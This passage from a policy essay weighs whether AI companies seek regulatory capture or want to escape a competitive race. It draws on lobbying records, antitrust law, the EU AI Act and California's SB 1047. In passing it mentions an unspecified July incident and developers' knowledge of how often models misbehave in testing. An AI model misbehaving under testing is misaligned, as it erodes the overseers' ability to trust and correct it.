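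The packers' story supports the critics less than they think, because Newman thought the packers were defending themselves against other people's bills. If AI companies are behaving the same way, they are reacting to a threat. One possible threat is the bill to ban artificial superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay. Malone News's own timeline begins with that bill. A company facing a ban has good reason to propose audits instead. But Amodei had been recommending tests and audits for three years, so the bill can explain at most the timing of his essay.

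Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) compares the AI companies to the airlines that the Civil Aeronautics Board protected from new competitors. This is the best precedent available, but the board had the power to decide how many competitors the public needed. A safety regulator judges whether a product is dangerous, and any number of companies can pass. The comparison would be much stronger if an AI agency could refuse a licence because the market already had enough suppliers.

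Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* offers a closer analogy from medicine, an imagined case in which the makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could get through it. The regulator's stated purpose would be safety and any firm could apply, but the cost and design of the process would still keep the established firms' competitors out. The question for AI rules is therefore how they would affect different kinds of developer.

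### Who would lose

The most familiar argument, which Townhall makes, is that start-ups could not afford the fixed cost of an audit. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If a law ever required spending on that scale, most start-ups could not raise the $200 million a year.

A size threshold ordinarily favors small developers, because those below it have nothing to comply with. This weakens Townhall's warning that if Congress ties federal approval to model size, Anthropic will clear the threshold and start-ups will not. Lawfare noted that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The firms at risk are therefore those about to cross the threshold. They are few and well funded, but they are also the most likely to take customers from the leaders,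 so they are the firms an incumbent would most want to stop.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic, having accepted evaluators voluntarily, would gain a competitive advantage if the state also imposed them on companies that had not chosen them, because this would raise its rivals' costs. The newspaper adds that Anthropic is both making the moral case for regulation and standing to profit from it.

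Open models raise a separate problem. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed and says its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford an audit. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot take them back, monitor how people use them or stop someone from removing the safeguards. A law that required developers to do any of these things would rule out open release, no matter how much money the developer had. It would also protect closed developers from competing models that customers can run without paying those developers. This seems the strongest part of the charge, because it does not depend on rivals struggling with compliance costs. However, the lack of control over published weights is also the main safety worry about open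 models, so a restriction on them would look the same whether its supporters feared the competition or the danger.

Critics also ask why the companies want audits rather than liability. Townhall complains that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic far more than an audit. *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), an earlier Il Foglio article, doubts that incidents like July's call for a global agreement on the pace of technology, and instead proposes certified containment, rapid reporting and full civil liability for negligent releases. Steven Shavell set out economists' standard reply in 1984. A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability deters too little when the possible harm exceeds that. Amodei fears damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, which would bankrupt almost any company. This argument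 justifies adding regulation to liability but not replacing liability with it, so Sacks's suspicion would be well founded if the companies asked for approval that shielded them from lawsuits.

Finally, critics point to the companies' plans to sell shares. Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to American regulators before Amodei published his essay. Townhall notes that the company lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, and calls a moat that taxpayers build and staff "the cheapest advantage available". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. His newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering. Karpf does not oppose regulation. He agrees that commercial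 competition makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that the industry cannot restrain itself.

A share offering gives Anthropic a motive to look safe and to promise investors protection from competitors, but also a motive to promise fast growth, which slower development would undermine. The offering is therefore weak evidence of whether safety rules serve the company's interests. It also cannot explain why Amodei asked for much the same rules in 2023, when a public listing was years away.

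### Permission to cooperate

The request for help with antitrust law alarmed critics most. Amodei wrote that coordination would sometimes need government mediation or an antitrust waiver, and that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off all his alarm bells. He said they wanted barriers to entry that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

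Smaller developers objected too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, saw another effort by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules. He accepted that the risks were real but said the solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to AI companies agreeing to slow development together. The Sherman Act forbids unreasonable agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or simply limiting output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a pact, says a court could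 see a joint promise to slow AI development as a limit on output. A plan to do safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable would look very different. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

Current and former antitrust officials nonetheless doubt that the companies need an exemption, according to remarks collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. The two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyber threats. OpenAI's chief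 lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver for such talks.

The officials and Amodei are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Sharing a newly discovered weakness in a model resembles what the agencies approved in 2014, so a waiver for it looks unnecessary. An agreement on how fast to improve models is different, and nobody has shown that existing law would allow it. Sacks's advice has the same legal problem. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it", which would be an agreement between competitors not to make a product.

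Subscribers to the companies' chatbots have already sued, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They allege that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September were an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. No court has ruled on that claim, but the suit shows that the companies' fear of antitrust law is reasonable.

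A law that limited every developer's pace would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying Congress and would not need a private agreement. They could also lobby for it together. In 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws to hurt the trucking industry, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not punish companies for jointly seeking legislation, even to damage competitors. American law therefore gives incumbents more freedom to ask the government for a restraint than to agree on one themselves. Kolko thought the trusts took roughly this route after their private pools failed. His work also contains a precedent for the waiver request, in businesses that wanted a trade commission to tell them in advance which agreements were lawful.

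### The companies' reply

The main reply is that no company can slow down alone. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives the first developer's profit, using invented figures, and the second faces the same choice.

| Profit (invented units) | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 10 | 2 |
| Developer races | 14 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns 4 more by racing. Both therefore race and earn 6, though each would earn 10 if both paced. A fine of more than 4 for racing would make pacing the better choice for each, so both would be better off under a law that imposed one. A developer in this position can sincerely ask for regulation and still decline to pace on its own.

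Amodei makes this kind of argument. He wrote that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom", and that regulating every American frontier company was the most effective way to pace development because it would also bind unwilling companies. Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* reports that in July 2026 senior staff at several leading laboratories also signed a statement about the strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The chatbot subscribers now cite that statement as a sign that the alleged conspiracy was already forming.

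It can serve both purposes because the table describes a cartel equally well. If racing is replaced with cutting prices, the table fits the steelmakers who met at the Waldorf-Astoria in 1907, each of whom wanted the others to keep their prices up. The two cases differ in how they affect people outside the industry. Steel customers paid more when the agreement held, whereas the public gains from slower AI development if it prevents a disaster worse than the delay. Whether Amodei is proposing a cartel therefore depends largely on how dangerous the models are, which economic theory cannot determine.

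The race argument is also incomplete. Some companies have slowed down alone, at least briefly. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July incident, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a post in which Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays support Sacks's claim that nobody needs permission to slow down, although a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the sustained slowdown Amodei wants. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to race. Amodei includes them only in his third step, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join.

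A second reply is that a company's motive does not show that its proposal is bad. Goble, who is suspicious of the companies, writes in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist" and recommends looking at who could afford to comply. Il Foglio's earlier article similarly separates the parts of Amodei's plan. Giving outsiders access to Anthropic's offices is a credible sign of belief because the company gives up money and secrecy, while the other two steps would bind competitors. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since a sacrifice that shows sincerity at first can later give the company an advantage.

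Amodei denies even having a commercial motive to warn about AI's risks. Angelo (2026) reported in *Fortune* that he said "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" and that calling one's own models dangerous is poor marketing. This is too simple, because a warning that a model is dangerous also suggests to customers and investors that it is powerful. But warnings also encourage lawsuits, public hostility and bills to ban the product. Townhall, citing CNBC, said that Anthropic's prospectus would list the backlash against AI as a risk to the business.

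Companies also know things that officials do not. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has defended industry's part in policymaking for that reason. Sacks concedes the point in his post, telling Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Developers know how fast their unreleased models are improving and how often those models misbehave in testing, so a legislature that refused to hear them would write worse rules.

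Regulators can need the companies' knowledge without trusting their advice. An incumbent may want to block a rival's product, as in Callander and Li's case of RCA, which warned regulators off FM radio. By that reasoning, officials should be most sceptical when Anthropic warns about open models, which compete with its own, and somewhat less sceptical when it warns about the most advanced models, where it expects to lead. Independent evaluators with access to the laboratories could reduce the need to take the companies' word.

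Anthropic's last reply is that it has been consistent. Amodei writes that the company has advocated regulation since its early years, even though doing so has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Sacks agrees about the consistency, and calls the latest proposals a repackaging of "what Dario has always wanted", but the two disagree about what it proves. In July 2023 Anthropic was small and far behind OpenAI, so it had little market share to protect and would have found an expensive audit harder to afford than Google or Microsoft would. That makes it more likely that Anthropic believed in the danger. Self-interest is still possible, because Anthropic was already one of the few companies with the money and staff to pass whatever test the government set.

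### What each side should expect to see

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what the companies will support and how they will behave when a bill is moving.

| Evidence | If the companies want to keep rivals out | If the companies want to escape a race |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Low enough to catch developers well behind the leaders | High enough to cover only the frontier, leaders included |
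| Requirements | Mostly what the leaders already do | New limits that slow the leaders too |
| Open models | Restrictions regardless of what a model can do | Restrictions that begin at a dangerous level of capability |
| Liability | Approval that replaces it | Approval in addition to it |
| Conduct before any law | Little change until rivals must change too | Costly steps, at least where rivals cannot exploit them |
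| Strict bills aimed at the leaders | Opposition | Support, or objections that would not weaken the main duties |

Support for a strict bill aimed at the leaders is the most informative of these, because a company can announce principles without giving anything up, but it makes a sacrifice when it backs a law that mainly burdens itself. The row on open models is the least informative, because open models will probably reach dangerous capabilities eventually, and from then on both explanations predict restrictions. As Anthropic moves onto the stock market, economists may also learn something from how its share price changes when a safety bill advances. A rise would suggest that investors expect the bill to protect the company from rivals, although it could also mean that they had feared a harsher bill.

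The evidence so far is mixed. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, a government power to block either step, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. These rules would constrain Anthropic as much as any other developer and go well beyond what it does now. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot easily check how much it has given up.

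The White House accord of September fits a different pattern. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post that accuses the companies of capture, points out that every signatory already had the safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight that the accord describes. The accord adds that such measures may make sense to write into law, which would leave smaller developers to catch up. But it has no enforcement mechanism, so for now it keeps nobody out, and it asks less of the signatories than they had publicly demanded that month. A company would want binding rules whether it was trying to keep rivals out or to escape a race.

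## Do AI companies use their influence to weaken and delay rules?

Sacks and Andreessen fear that AI companies will get rules that protect them. Several academic studies are based on the opposite concern, that the companies' influence will leave the public with weak rules, late rules or none. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes "a swift and aggressive narrative attack on AI regulation" and says the federal government has completely reversed its stance.

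Using influence to weaken or delay rules is the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss describe, and it is hard to prove. A historian can compare a law's text with what the industry requested, but has no such text when no law passes. Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects, so anyone who blames the companies for the lack of a law has to show that Congress would have passed one without their influence.

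### What policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI.

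| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding and computing power that shape research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
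| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload: submitting more than officials can read | 1 |

To set the agenda, companies tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China, or they present safety and innovation as opposites. They also prefer to argue about technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, which it knows far better than its critics do. Another expert said lobbyists get meetings easily because politicians worry that refusing one will look like a snub.

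Companies' influence on academic research is less visible. University researchers often need industry's computers to study large models, and this favours questions that interest the companies. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had ties to DeepMind. A large share had.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. One described attempts to dilute the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. The use of regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they were not trying to shut out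 competitors. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The argument that developers lack successful businesses is weaker now that Anthropic is moving onto the stock market.

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how much it has changed policy. Experts who had just read a list of channels may also have named some they would not have thought of unprompted. A sample without anyone from the developers is likely to find industry influence more worrying than a mixed sample would. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate is still going on, and say that agenda-setting and self-regulation can both be beneficial.

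### Safety work as a reason to wait

Several of the experts worried that companies were setting the agenda by writing their own safety policies before governments had written any. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) develops this into a theory. It borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between two ways of reducing the burden of a law. A company can avoid the law by redesigning what it does, as file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright, or it can get the law changed, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technology companies present as protecting the public can serve both purposes.

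Google's 2021 response to the draft AI Act has been cited as an example of avoidance. Google wanted the Act to prioritize privacy-enhancing methods such as federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices without collecting their data in one place. It also pointed out that developers using such methods could not show that they met the draft's requirements for datasets, or give regulators direct access to the data.

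Safety testing can help companies change the law. The large developers have published frameworks with "if-then" commitments, promising stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability. They also tell legislators that the science of testing is too young to write into law. In 2023 OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" and suggested that governments help develop them. In 2024 Amodei, responding to a California safety bill, wrote that the immaturity of testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge compare the strategy to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that an approaching wildfire has nothing left to burn there.

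Amodei may have been right. Immature tests are a sound reason not to write particular tests into law, whoever makes the argument. Yew and Judge describe an effect that the technology can have. They do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that the companies' stated reasons are false. Much of their evidence consists of arguments that companies have made or could make, which does not show that the arguments worked.

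In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that open-source software was outside the AI Act. The final Act largely matches that request, exempting open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. But volunteer programmers and academics who share their code also had reasons to want the exemption, so the match does not show that Google's request led to it.

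The theory also predicts that voluntary commitments will reduce the pressure for binding law. The three state frontier laws came after the companies began publishing their frameworks in 2023, so the commitments did not prevent legislation. They may have delayed it or made it milder, but Yew and Judge's method cannot measure either effect.

### Capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

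The mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate), market influence, elusion of the law, and influence over public debate and knowledge. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to develop the list from news reports and from research on industries such as tobacco, oil and drugs. Birhane and colleagues then used 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the European negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

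The most common group was influence over public debate. Elusion of the law came next, and consisted mostly of companies ignoring or misreading antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Birhane and colleagues also found that people in the stories argued against regulation in 49 of the 100 articles. The most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest.

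These frequencies depend heavily on who chose the articles.

| Share of articles with each item | Articles that researchers had shared (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

Lobbying appears in ten of the 25 shared articles but in only about two of the 75 from Reuters. People who study capture naturally share stories about lobbying, while a wire service covering a summit reports what ministers and executives say in public, and private lobbying rarely produces a story. So neither figure is an estimate of how common lobbying is. The same problem affects the main finding. News reports consist largely of public statements, so a count based on them will find plenty of influence over public debate.

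Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any instance that either of them thought had too little evidence. This is a recognised way of classifying difficult material, and it removed simple mistakes. But the low initial agreement suggests that another team using the same definitions could get quite different totals.

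The definition of capture is also very broad. It covers sponsoring events, exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining about unfair rules, as well as bribery. Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism in 89 of the 100 articles, including 64 of the 75 from Reuters. A measure this sensitive makes it hard to distinguish capture from ordinary disagreement over a proposed rule. Including lawbreaking is especially odd, because a company that infringes copyright has not captured the copyright regulator, and a court may soon order it to pay damages. Birhane and colleagues answer that repeated violations call enforcement into question and may accustom people to companies operating beyond the rules. That could happen, but showing it would take evidence about what enforcers did.

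They also describe officials who repeat industry's arguments, most often about competitiveness. But a government may want economic growth for its own reasons and adopt the competitiveness argument without any persuasion from companies.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the study descriptive and interpretive, say that it does not quantify how much capture occurs, and do not claim that the tactics caused any regulatory outcome. Yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which their count alone cannot support. The list of mechanisms is more useful than the totals, because investigators can use it to decide where to look.

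### Lobbyists and former officials

Unlike news coverage, lobbying records don't depend on what reporters find interesting. For *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched disclosures to the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, had worked on these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11 per cent, in 2022. Because one lobbyist may serve many clients, they also counted each pairing of lobbyist and client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the 6,110 pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients for the rest.

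The total includes anyone who reported the subject even once, so it covers far more than opposition to safety rules. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and then Intuit, which makes tax software. The list of the largest clients also includes Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Each of the 31 clients on it hired at least 28 lobbyists. The method also misses some lobbying, since a client working on data centres may write only "energy infrastructure" on the form.

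Tanglis and O'Grady say that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their figures fit that claim, but they also fit the possibility that bills attract lobbyists. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Companies would hire more lobbyists in response to those bills whether or not the lobbyists could stop them.

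Frontier developers' lobbying spending has grown quickly from a low base. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same period and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. From July to September, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than any other big technology company and well over OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

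POGO put the combined total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in that quarter at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, although the three reported sums add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia reported its costs under the tax code's definition and the other two used the lobbying law's, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

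Lobbying disclosure forms record the subject of lobbying but not the client's position, so a company that wanted stronger oversight would fill one in the same way as a company that wanted none. OpenAI reported contacts about safety oversight, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This was an exaggeration, as POGO's own report notes that some companies favour more oversight.

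People who move between government and industry may matter more than money. The best-known case is Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral. He had criticized the technology industry in office, but he then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from some of the AI Act's requirements, according to two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The Birhane study found ten revolving-door cases in the articles it examined, six American, three British and one French. In four, officials held stakes in companies while in office.

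A former official can give an employer access to government, and an official who hopes for such a job may go easy on the industry while still in office. The cases above are evidence of access. Nobody has yet shown that an official softened an AI rule in the hope of a job. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered. Some expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret, because the few people who had written them would be valuable to the companies.

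People who change jobs do not always adopt their new employers' views. Stosz, who left the federal testing agency for a laboratory that tests models for the AI companies, has publicly accused those companies of wanting to choose their own auditors. Companies have also paid for technical staff in congressional offices. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical expertise makes offices less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation. That weakens rules, though some of them may have been bad.

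### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, but on opposing sides. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, back Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Anthropic and Amodei help fund Public First, which wants stricter rules. A central dispute between the two groups is whether a federal law should override state AI laws.

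| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The group's success rate is therefore weak evidence of its influence. Backing near-certain winners can still buy goodwill, as White (2026) argues about both cryptocurrency and AI committees in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

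Leading the Future won its most prominent victory in June, when Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The group had spent $8 million against him, while Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. Because the anti-regulation side won with about half as much money, the result is poor evidence that spending decides elections. The campaign may still have frightened other state legislators who were considering AI bills, though nobody has measured that effect. It also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman cancelled after protests from OpenAI's employees.

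Its most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham lost a Senate seat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Reports put the spending for her at $4.1 million to $4.8 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives the higher figure, which includes spending by a second, closely linked committee. Public First also had losses, but two candidates it supported who had written state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won seats in the House.

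White counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election and found that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of them. The committees spent $74.7 million on the losing sides, but more than $64 million of this was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race, so the total mostly reflects crypto's losses rather than AI's. Treating AI money as a single bloc is also misleading, since White's list of victories includes Rutinel's, which Leading the Future's backers probably did not welcome.

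The defeats don't show that voters rejected the industry's position on regulation. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The evidence that AI itself had become unpopular is stronger. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thought members of Congress would now fear those voters more than the industry's money.

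A donor may not get what it wants even when its candidate wins. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then publicly supported state AI regulation.

### Whether influence has changed the rules

Tran and colleagues summarise political science research on whether lobbying changes federal regulations in other fields. Early studies of public comments found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence over agencies, but later work with more data, by Susan Yackee and others, found that they did. More recently, a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of the time agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, apparently so that the rule would survive a challenge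 in court. An agency's visible response to industry comments is therefore a poor measure of industry's influence.

Congress is a better place to look for corrosive capture in AI, because opponents of a bill need much less support than its advocates do. The advocates must win both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without those 60 votes. A group that wants no new law can lose most of its races and still prevent one, so its defeats are weak evidence that it has no power.

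The same obstacles can work against the industry. The Senate rejected the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and the three frontier laws followed. The companies' influence did not secure the change that would have helped them most, although it may have helped to prevent federal rules.

The next Congress will provide a partial test of whether AI companies weaken and delay rules. From January, a party whose voters want more regulation will control both chambers, and several of its new members campaigned for it. If a safety bill then fails, its sponsors will be able to see who demanded which amendments and which senators withheld their votes. That would be much better evidence of the companies' influence than a count of lobbyists, though Trump could veto a bill that the companies had failed to weaken.

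## What AI developers asked for and what the laws say

Some of this evidence exists for bills that legislatures have already considered, because companies wrote letters requesting particular changes and legislators published successive drafts. If a later draft includes a change that a company requested, that does not prove the company caused it, but it is better evidence than a chief executive's testimony, especially where the letter and the testimony disagree.

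### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models, which have many possible uses, did not fit this scheme. In 2022 the national governments negotiating the text considered applying the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people could use in a high-risk way, which would have covered nearly every large language model.

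In September 2022 OpenAI privately sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and published it in June 2023. By then Altman had called for a licensing agency in testimony to the US Senate. Eight days after testifying, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

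The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 created separate duties for developers of general-purpose models instead of treating the models as high-risk by default. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct, after lobbying by Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. The compromise reached in December kept the duties but split them into two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they exceed that threshold.

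The companies did not start the EU AI Act, and they opposed the part that affected them most. They probably loosened the law, since OpenAI got the classification it had asked for. Google and Microsoft wanted the same thing, though, and nobody can separate OpenAI's influence from theirs. The companies still ended up with more regulation than the Commission first proposed, because the 2021 text had no rules for general-purpose models.

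The developers also disagreed about the result. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code to help them comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 with support from advocacy groups that worried about catastrophic risk. No AI company had asked for it. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A new state agency would have overseen these developers, and the attorney general could have sued them for poor precautions before any harm occurred.

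Anthropic offered in July to support the bill if legislators amended it. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions to prescribe, so the state should let companies design their own and hold them liable for any catastrophe that followed. It asked legislators to remove most enforcement before harm occurred and to drop the new agency. In August an Assembly committee removed the agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Wiener said the amendments addressed Anthropic's main concerns, though he had not accepted all its requests. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this.

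This is the best-documented case of an AI company changing a safety bill, and the change loosened it. Carpenter and Moss's requirements of intent and effective action look easy to meet, because the request, the amendment and the sponsor's acknowledgement are all public. It is much less clear whether the change went against the public interest. Requiring specific precautions too early could have done harm, but Shavell's objection to relying on liability alone also applies.

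OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill despite the amendments. OpenAI wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier safety instead. Meta objected that developers of open models could not control what other people did with them. Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a threshold based on size and cost would miss smaller specialised models that might be just as dangerous. Members of Congress from his own party had also opposed the bill, so the veto does not show which objection persuaded him.

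### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

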